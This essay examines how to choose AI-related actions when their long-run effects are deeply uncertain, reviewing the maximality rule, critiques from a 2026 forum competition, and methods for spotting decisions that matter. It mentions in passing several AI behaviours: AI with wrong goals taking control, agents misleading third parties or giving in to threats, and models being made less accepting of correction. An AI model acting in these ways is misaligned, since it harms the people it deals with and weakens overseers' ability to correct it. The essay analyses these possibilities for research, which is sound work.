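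He thinks any single probability would be arbitrary here, so he uses a set of probabilities that covers every reasonable way of weighing the evidence. One act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Philosophers call this the maximality rule.

Suppose that publishing the method for following instructions does 10 units of good if it mainly prevents accidents, and 10 units of harm if it mainly speeds up the race. If reasonable probabilities of the good outcome run from 40% to 70%, the expected value runs from −2 to +4. Under the rule, publishing is then neither better nor worse than keeping the method secret. An extra benefit of one unit would shift the range to −1 to +5, and publishing would still be neither better nor worse. Publishing is better only if the extra benefit is more than two units.

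DiGiovanni's example is research meant to keep AI systems under human control. He divides possible futures into four groups, then guesses how much the research changes the probability of each and how good each would be, in arbitrary units. The table shows one set of his guesses.

| Future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals takes control | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
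| Well-meaning people stay in control | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent people take control | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0.0000 |
| Total | | | +0.0058 |

If the good human-led future is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, its contribution falls to +0.0020 and the total becomes −0.0122. DiGiovanni considers both values reasonable, partly because nobody knows how carefully people would think before making their values permanent. In another version, he changes only the research's effect on the probabilities, and the total goes from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

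He describes the inputs as wild guesses. The first result also depends heavily on an input he left unchanged. The research makes an AI takeover two percentage points less likely, but makes the good human-led future only one point more likely. On those figures, the research does good overall only if the human-led future is worth more than 1.42, about twice the value of the future under AI. If both points went to the human-led future, the threshold would be 0.7. Evidence about what is likely to happen instead of a takeover could therefore settle much of the disagreement, even if people couldn't foresee everything else.

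### Whether a best guess is enough

Greaves and MacAskill treat unknown possibilities like any other uncertainty. A decision-maker can give a probability and a value to "everything I haven't thought of" and then choose the act that looks best. On this view, a person in the Middle Ages could have chosen rationally and still been badly wrong.

DiGiovanni replies that people facing ordinary uncertainty can at least describe the possible outcomes. He sees no way to value outcomes nobody can describe except by making up a number. This is a strong objection, because the medieval reformer would have had no basis for choosing between +5 and −5 for everything he hadn't thought of. Greaves and MacAskill offer a way to reach a decision, but the estimated direction of the effect may still depend on an arbitrary number.

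Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that uncertainty about AI risk is wide enough to undermine the case for reducing it. They think no reasonable set of beliefs includes one on which such work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this underestimates the chance that the work backfires, for example by making companies complacent. The main dispute is whether a reasonable person could expect the work to do more harm than good, and Greaves and MacAskill's figure assumes that they could not.

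Some critics cite people's record as forecasters. Lewis, in a comment that DiGiovanni quotes, argues that people's guesses about hard geopolitical questions do better than chance, so their guesses about which acts are better should also be of some use. But that record comes from questions whose answers forecasters later learn, such as the outcome of an election or a war. Nobody has ever found out whether a guess about an act's total consequences was right, so the record is better evidence for guesses about the next few years than for guesses about the whole future.

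*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) distinguishes a difficult question from a hopeless one. Calling people clueless implies that they couldn't reach a reasonable view however carefully they investigated, which is a very strong claim to make before investigating. DiGiovanni accepts that somebody might find a good argument about a particular pair of acts, but he thinks the burden of proof is high. Even if he is right about today's evidence, people still have a reason to look for more.

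### The competition of August 2026

In August 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It received 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The judges were DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton, who had worked with him on related research, and the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen. They awarded three prizes but withheld another of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Two of the judges had an obvious stake in the argument, so their decision is only weak evidence that it withstands criticism, but the judges also gave detailed objections to the essays.

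Elliott Thornley showed that the maximality rule excludes more acts than it seems to. Suppose someone is so uncertain about a claim that any probability from below 1% to above 99% is reasonable. They can choose a gamble that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, a gamble that saves 100 lives if it is false, or an act that saves one life for certain. Neither gamble is better than the certain option under every probability. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 lives on average whatever the probability is, so the rule excludes saving one life.

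More generally, if an act isn't the best under any reasonable probability, some lottery over the other acts is better under every reasonable probability. Thornley concludes that people should choose an act that is the single best option under at least one reasonable probability. For example, a company that can't decide between publishing its method and keeping it secret might be tempted to release a vague summary that helps hardly anyone. Thornley's argument gives the company a reason to reject the summary if it isn't the best option under any reasonable probability.

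Clifton called the argument "really neat" but thought that being best under one probability was very weak support, because the same act could be terrible under another. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one reasonable view, but on another, leaving to campaign for a pause might be far better. Thornley shows that total consequences can rule out some acts, but in the example with a range of −2 to +4, both publishing and secrecy pass his test, so the company still doesn't know which to choose.

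In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Magnus Vinding objects that the maximality rule lets a single dissenting view block any verdict. For example, under the rule, an act that would at worst add a nanosecond of torture to the world and at best save a group of people from being tortured for life isn't better than doing nothing.

Vinding prefers a measure that comes in degrees. One simple version, for an act whose range of expected values includes zero, is

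degree = (lowest value + highest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

A range from −1 to 100 gives 0.98, which is close to full support. The range of −2 to +4 for publishing the method gives 0.33. If an act has a near-term benefit of d and an unknown long-run effect between −h and +h, the formula reduces to d/h. A benefit of one unit gives a degree of support of 0.1 when h is 10 and 0.01 when h is 100, so doubt about the long run weakens a near-term reason but does not remove it.

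The measure can be negative for the act that people hoped to defend. DiGiovanni got two results, −0.0122 and +0.0058, by changing the value of the human-led future. For these results, the measure is −0.36, which counts against the safety research.

Mogensen found the essay clear and rigorous, but noted that the question of whether to prefer one act to another seems to need a yes or no answer. Clifton thought the ends of the range were too vague for people to use the measure in practice. He also pointed out that adding the same background events to two acts can reverse how the measure ranks them. DiGiovanni said that when he tries to weigh everything, he sees no reason to think the top of the range is further from zero than the bottom.

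DiGiovanni's objection is the most serious, because unknown possibilities affect exactly those end points. If a newly discovered way for publication to go wrong lowers the lowest value from −2 to −6, the degree falls from 0.33 to −0.2. Vinding correctly replies that his approach leaves far fewer cases undecided than the maximality rule does, but someone who can't estimate the worst case still can't rely on the answer.

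The other second prize went to a defence of bracketing by an author using the name Impartial Partially. Bracketing means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In the essay's version, the decision-maker considers each affected person separately, leaves out everyone for whom the choice could turn out to be either good or bad, and adds up the effects on the others. For example, if a change to a medical chatbot would clearly help a patient today, and nobody can tell how it would affect any particular person in the year 2300, the decision would be based on the patient's interests.

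This method is hard to apply to people who will exist only if the decision goes a certain way. Suppose Alice will be born and live happily only if the company changes the chatbot, and Bob only if it doesn't. If existing is good for them, Alice has a reason to favour the change and Bob to oppose it. There may be billions of people like each of them, and the company can't tell which group's interests add up to more. The company could leave out everyone who might never exist, but then it would also ignore any of them whose lives its choice made miserable.

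DiGiovanni said the essay had made him view this version of bracketing more favourably, but he doubted people could often use it to decide what to do. Mogensen praised the essay's rigour but worried that the results could depend on how one identifies people across different possible futures.

### Nearer outcomes as guides

A commenter on DiGiovanni's summary argued that cluelessness makes no practical difference, because if no act is better than another, people might as well do what they would have done anyway. DiGiovanni replied that his argument applies only to impartial comparisons of total consequences, and that people still have other reasons to act, such as rules against dishonesty and compassion for someone in front of them.

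This matters when those reasons conflict with a claim about the distant future. Suppose a company wants to hide a fault in its model because it believes its own success will be best for humanity in the long run. The rule against deceiving customers clearly counts against hiding the fault. Cluelessness weakens the company's excuse much more than it weakens that rule, because the supposed long-run benefit depends on a long chain of guesses.

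Doubt about the very distant future also doesn't rule out forecasts over shorter periods. Schwitzgebel thinks a nuclear war would plausibly be bad overall for the next thousand years, and that AI risk is worth taking seriously for its possible effects in six hundred years. He expects unpredictable effects to outweigh predictable ones somewhere between a thousand and a billion years from now. If AI makes some arrangements permanent within a few decades, a forecast may only have to cover those decades, a period much closer to the 20 years Rethink Priorities studied.

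A near-term outcome is a useful guide only if people know whether it makes the distant future better or worse. Say a developer is 90% sure that leaving a model's written reasoning out of training will keep it readable, and 60% sure that readable reasoning is good for the long run. If good and bad effects would be equally large, the decision has a 58% chance of helping (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

Better experiments could make the developer 99% sure about readability, but that would raise the overall figure only to about 60%. If the developer instead became 80% sure that readability is good in the long run, the figure would rise to 74%. If the developer had no idea whether readability was good in the long run, the figure would be 50% however well the experiments went. Laboratories can measure readability far more easily than its long-run value, so they may be tempted to improve the part of the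 forecast that matters less.

Vinding therefore favours research that improves such judgements, and accumulating money and skilled people that later decision-makers can direct as they learn more. DiGiovanni doubts that this avoids the problem, because money and people have side effects too. For example, a fund meant for AI safety could train engineers who go on to speed up AI development. But researchers could at least count how many of the people it trained did so, which is much easier than predicting the state of the world in a thousand years.

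A company can make many routine choices by comparing their near-term effects. For example, if two wordings of a refusal are equally honest and nobody has a serious argument that either would affect the distant future, the company can choose the one users find clearer.

Publishing the method for following instructions is harder to judge, because its possible effects on the race between developers are much larger than any convenience to users. The company could still investigate shorter-term questions, such as which competitors would adopt the method within a year and what they would use it for. If the answers narrowed the reasonable probabilities of a good outcome from 40–70% to 55–70%, the expected value would range from +1 to +4, and publishing would be better even under the maximality rule. The company would have to reconsider if someone later discovered a serious new way publishing could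 do harm.

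## Methods for finding the decisions that matter most

A company that makes hundreds of choices a month can't study each one as closely as the decision to publish its method for training models to follow instructions, so it needs a way to pick out the few that deserve that effort. Researchers have proposed at least four methods, each requiring different information.

| Method | What people put in | What they get | How it can go wrong |
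|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring significance, persistence and contingency | Estimates of three numbers | A ranking of decisions | Guesses look like measurements |
| Looking for critical junctures | Evidence about who could choose and which options were open | Periods that deserve attention | People recognise the period only afterwards |
| Looking for defaults nobody has set | A list of new things models can do | Topics to think about early | The list doesn't show which default is best |
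| Conditional forecasting | Forecasters' judgements about possible events | Warning signs worth watching | Preventing the warning sign may not prevent the harm |

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, rate the features of the world that a decision brings about. A feature is anything that makes the world better or worse, from a headache to the survival of civilisation. They use three quantities:

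- Significance is the average value the feature adds per year.
- Persistence is how long the feature lasts.
- Contingency is the share of that time for which the feature would not have existed without the decision.

Multiplying the three gives the value of the decision. In the earlier example, a reporting law stays in force for 50 years but would have passed two years later anyway. Its contingency is 2/50, or 4%, so if the law does 10 units of good a year, the original vote was worth 10 × 50 × 0.04 = 20 units. Persistence here counts every year the law is in force, so multiplying by contingency removes the 48 years in which the country would have had such a law anyway.

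*Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022) illustrates significance, persistence and contingency with spending by the city of Oslo. Flu vaccines and snow sculptures both last one winter, but the vaccines do more good (significance). Stone sculptures are less pretty than snow ones but last longer (persistence). For contingency, Jakob imagines two equally good improvements, one of which would arrive later than the other. Someone who can make only one of them happen today should choose the later one, because that brings it forward by more.

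When persistence and contingency are uncertain, multiplying their averages can overstate a decision's effect. Features that last a long time are often ones that many people want, which also makes them likely to come about anyway. Suppose a feature has an even chance of lasting 100 years with a contingency of 1%, or two years with a contingency of 90%. The decision is responsible for one year in the first case and 1.8 in the second, or 1.4 on average. Multiplying the average persistence of 51 years by the average contingency of 45.5% gives 23 years, about 17 times too many. It is safer to estimate the expected number of years the feature will exist with and without the decision, then subtract.

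MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as a useful heuristic and accept that other methods will suit some decisions better. The framework scores one feature at a time, so users have to think of the right features first.

### Critical junctures

Political scientists study "critical junctures", which *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines as fairly brief periods when people's choices are much more likely to affect some outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. Normally, existing rules and interests leave even powerful people with few options. During a juncture, those constraints loosen, somebody makes a choice, and a path-dependent process then narrows the options again.

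The same period can be critical for one institution but not for another. The autumn of 2023, when US and EU policymakers both decided to count training computation, may have been a critical juncture for reporting laws, but it had little to do with how models refuse requests.

The theory also directs attention to people with power. On Arthur's imaginary island, a dog running into the road might determine which side everyone drives on. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that governments chose the side in much of Europe. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French practice to countries including the Netherlands, Germany and Poland.

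Historians usually find junctures by working backward from a big change. That method misses the times when change was possible but didn't happen. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and the company took him back five days later. Someone looking only for lasting changes of leadership would skip that week, although it could have ended differently. Capoccia avoided this bias in a study of Europe between the world wars by including democracies that survived a crisis as well as those that collapsed.

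Capoccia and Kelemen recommend guarding against hindsight by reconstructing what the people involved could see at the time. Researchers should consider only alternatives that were available to someone then, preferably ones that were narrowly rejected. Records of rejected options are often as good as records of the chosen one.

They also suggest a score for how critical a juncture was:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

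P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Suppose a month of negotiations raises the probability of an outcome ten years later from 10% to 60%. The score is 0.5/1.51 × ln(120), or about 1.6. An hour-long decision that raises the probability of an outcome ten hours later from 90% to 95% scores about 0.1.

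Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect anyone to calculate such scores routinely. The formula mainly makes historians' disagreements explicit, and someone living through the month of negotiations wouldn't know P₁ or T₁. *The Importance of Ideas* (2007) criticised earlier frameworks as "entirely postdictive" and proposed one with a predictive element.

Predictions of this kind are also hard to test. If a critical juncture can end with everything back where it started, almost no outcome would prove the prediction wrong. A forecaster could make the prediction testable by writing down beforehand which choice is open, who will make it, and what will become harder to change within, say, three years.

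### Defaults that nobody has set

Forethought proposes watching for "wet cement" moments, when a model gains a new ability or a new kind of use and nobody has yet established how it should behave. This search is narrower and more practical than looking for critical junctures, because a company knows which features it is about to launch.

One of Forethought's examples is how AI agents treat third parties, people who are neither the agent's owner nor its developer. These interactions are still rare, and models handle them inconsistently. A Claude model running a vending machine might give a customer who asks nicely far too large a discount, or it might bargain extremely hard. It isn't settled how honest agents will be with strangers, how far an owner can tell an agent to mislead them, or whether an agent will give in to threats. Forethought thinks these defaults could become harder to change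 than refusals have been, because people find social norms harder to break than habits with software.

Its other main example is what a model does with things it happens to observe. An assistant with access to a camera can infer a great deal that its user never told it. If it sees a bottle of heart medicine on the desk while helping to plan a mountain hike, mentioning the medicine may seem intrusive, but ignoring it may seem careless. Forethought adds that it may already be getting harder to change how much certainty models express about their own nature and who owns their memory of past conversations.

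Reviewing 50 new features a year, at ten hours each, would take only about a quarter of one employee's time, which could be worthwhile even if only one or two of the features turned out to matter. But the review only identifies a topic, and the company would still have to work out what to do about it. Forethought also accepts that it may be wrong about individual cases.

Defaults are also easier to change in the first months after a launch, because few customers depend on them yet, just as few typists depended on QWERTY in 1880. A company could use those months to try several defaults on different groups of users and tell everyone that the behaviour may change.

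### Conditional forecasting

Forecasters can also estimate how much an event in the next few years would change their view of the distant future. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find the most informative events. The team, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (a world population below 5,000) by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that probability. The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

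Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. The team used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, meaning the expected change in the forecast from learning the answer.

One simple way to measure how much an event matters is the average size of the change it makes to a forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 10%. Event A has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 60%. Event B has a 40% chance of happening and would raise it to only 16%.

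| | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 60% | 9.5% | 1.0 point |
| Event B | 16% | 6% | 4.8 points |

Event B is the better one to watch, although A would be far more shocking.

The team compared 13 of its questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because people on those websites pick questions that interest them and aren't trying to learn about extinction.

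The best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, resolved only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The best of the popular questions resolved 0.3%. McCaslin and colleagues warn that their eight forecasters spent a minute or less per question judging very unlikely events decades away.

A more basic difficulty is that an informative event isn't necessarily something people should try to cause or prevent, because the study didn't require the links between events to be causal. One question was whether AI systems would, by 2030, take away important rights from many people in some country, for example by keeping at least 5% of voters out of a national election. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if this happened as if it didn't. Will Aldred, a reader commenting on McCaslin and colleagues' online summary, objected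 that such a warning could also reduce the danger by frightening governments into acting. Avital Morris, a member of the team, replied that only four to six experts had answered each such question. In a related study, a similar group had expected warning events that killed many people to lower the risk, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

Forecasters can avoid some of this difficulty by estimating the effects of choices directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4% with stronger safeguards on AI models and a law making DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. These estimates are closer to what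 a decision-maker needs, but they assess several measures together, so they can't show what any one company's safeguard contributes.

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* describes a workshop where participants forecast the effects of particular policies. The group that considered limits on computation thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh any harm from a more intense race.

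Some forecasters in this field have already underestimated AI, and others have overestimated it. Most participants in the biosecurity study thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks needed to build a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI models to complete the three main tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

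After seeing those results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together. Better evidence could explain this, but so could having seen one another's forecasts.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two Claude models. The controls didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The official answer would therefore leave out an event that mattered to a policymaker who wanted to know whether governments would intervene in AI releases.

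*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying forecasts to observable triggers, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and asking how forecasts would change under different policies. Ten questions from the original study are open to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that runs until 2100. Once the first questions resolve in 2030, researchers can check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted.

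### People who tried to act early

In a few historical cases, people thought they had identified an important decision in advance. Katja Grace studied two of them in 2015 reports for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split. He patented the idea and had the British authorities keep the patent secret so that Germany wouldn't learn from it. In early 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing results that could help someone build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and in April German physicists alerted their government to the possibility of nuclear explosives. Grace concluded that Szilard had limited success persuading his colleagues.

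Szilard had more success in 1940, when American physicists began to hold back their results. One of these results concerned graphite, which works well in a reactor if it is pure enough. A German team tested impure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed Germany, which might not have built a bomb in time anyway. Szilard also helped write Albert Einstein's letter that encouraged President Roosevelt to support uranium research. His largest effect may therefore have been to speed up the development of the weapon he feared, although he did it to stop Germany from building one first.

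Szilard foresaw the technology accurately, but his secrecy plan needed nearly every leading laboratory to agree. Developers who want to protect readable reasoning need the same kind of agreement among AI laboratories.

In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as the experiments proved much safer than feared.

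The meeting clearly changed how laboratories worked, but it probably didn't prevent a disaster, because there was little danger. Its effect on institutions may have been more lasting. American laboratories still have the committees created under the guidelines, and the scientists' caution may have helped prevent stricter laws that Congress considered in 1977. Grace found that the dangers the scientists had in mind were fairly immediate, so the case is weak evidence that people can identify important decisions decades ahead.

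Spaceguard, the search for dangerous asteroids, is a better example, and Thorstad accepts it as one. NASA outlined the survey in 1992 at the request of Congress, and in 1998 it set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide within ten years, a goal it reached a little late. None of the large asteroids it found is on course to hit Earth in the next century.

So far, the survey has added to what people know without changing what will happen. If it had found an asteroid on a collision course, governments would have had decades to respond, and in 2022 NASA showed that a spacecraft can shift a small asteroid's orbit. Astronomers also had advantages that Szilard lacked. Asteroids follow predictable paths, finding one sooner is almost certainly good, and one country could pay for the search without anyone else's cooperation.

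These three cases can't show how often early action works. People remember Szilard because somebody did build the bomb, while most scientists who warned about inventions that came to nothing are forgotten.

### Scoring two AI decisions

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two choices deserves more staff time. The first is whether to launch a model in March or in June, when a rival will launch an equally capable one. The second is whether its agents must be truthful with strangers even if their owners would prefer them to mislead. The inputs below are invented.

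| | Release date | Default for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | People have a model this capable | Agents across the industry are honest with strangers |
| Significance | 100 units a year | 20 units a year |
| Persistence | 10 years | 20 years |
| Contingency | 2.5% | 10% |
| Score | 25 units | 40 units |

The release date has a contingency of 2.5% because three months is 2.5% of ten years. The default has a contingency of 10% if customers, competitors or legislators would have made agents honest for an average of 18 of the 20 years anyway.

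The default scores higher, but modest changes to the inputs can reverse the order.

| Change | Release date | Default for agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 40 |
| The rival would have launched in April | 8 | 40 |
| Nobody else would have launched for a year | 100 | 40 |
| Honesty lasts five years, not 20 | 25 | 10 |
| The default's contingency is 2% | 25 | 8 |
| Honesty has a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years | 25 | 60 |

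The default would rank below the release date if any one of its three estimates were more than 60% too high, and nobody knows them that precisely. The release date's score depends on two estimates, its significance and the length of the head start. If each of these five estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, independently of the others, the default has only about a 62% chance of being the more important choice. If its score were 16 times as high as the release date's, the chance would be about 96%.

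So the method can separate decisions whose scores differ enormously, but not ones that have similar scores. Using the same figures, launching a day earlier would score about 0.3 units, so the developer could safely leave that choice to whoever runs the website.

Doubt about whether a decision helps or harms can also change the ranking. Suppose each decision might do as much harm as good, and the developer is 90% sure that an earlier launch is beneficial. The launch then has an expected value of 25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 20 units. The default matches this only if the developer is at least 75% sure that honest agents are better in the long run. If someone has no justified view about whether the decisions help or harm, no score can settle the choice.

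The biggest risk is leaving out a feature. Suppose an early launch has a 1% chance of determining which company is ahead when some arrangement becomes permanent, and the difference between the companies is worth 50 units a year for 1,000 years. That adds 500 units to the release date's score, far more than anything in the tables. A release date often has little to do with who is really ahead, so 1% may be much too high. But a developer that never considered this possibility would have left the most important input out of its ranking.

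### Making decisions easy to reverse

If people can't reliably tell which decisions will last, they can try to make all of them easier to change. Forethought calls this building transition infrastructure. A company could draft an alternative specification and prepare training data for it. It could also release a model with the alternative behaviour to a limited group, so that the public gets used to the idea before a change becomes urgent.

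One of Forethought's candidates is corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction from people. Anthropic's constitution mentions that the company may in future want Claude to rely more on its own judgement of what is good. Forethought finds the case for such a change compelling but calls it disputed. Preparing for the change would be useful if it proved right, but would also give a company under pressure a tested way to make its models less obedient before anyone knew whether that was safe.

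Making decisions easier to reverse also makes any good choice easier to undo. A company that can replace its specification in a day can also drop a rule that stops its models from favouring the government. The slow process of getting lawyers, engineers and executives to agree would no longer protect that rule.

In an example with invented numbers, a good default does one unit of good a year and a bad one does one unit of harm. Without preparation, a company has a 5% chance of reversing either one each year, so each lasts 20 years on average. Preparation raises the chance of reversing the bad default to 25% a year, so it lasts four years on average.

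| Effect of preparation on good defaults | Average life of a bad default | Average life of a good default | Preparation helps if the default's chance of being good is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rises to 7% a year | 4 years | 14 years | 74% |
| Reversal rises to 25% a year | 4 years | 4 years | 50% |

In the second row, preparation shortens the duration of good and bad defaults equally, so it helps only if the default was more likely to be bad than good. Expiry clauses in laws involve the same trade-off. Preparation is most valuable when it makes mistakes easier to correct without making good rules much easier to abandon.

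A company could get closer to that by separating the engineering work from the permission to use it. It could keep training data for an alternative ready, but require a public explanation and the agreement of several teams before anyone used it. This would also delay good changes, though by weeks rather than the months needed to build everything from scratch.

A company could also deliberately leave a few defaults hard to change. Forethought looks for behaviour that would be good whether AI progresses slowly or quickly. It suggests consistent honesty and impartiality as candidates, but finds very few others. Even a sensible default can be wrong in a future nobody has considered, so a company that locked in dozens of them would probably lock in some mistakes.

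Some decisions can't be made reversible. A company can't recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. It would do better to spend its limited time for careful review on decisions like releasing weights, and let staff experiment more freely with the wording of a refusal, since it can prepare a replacement for a refusal default.
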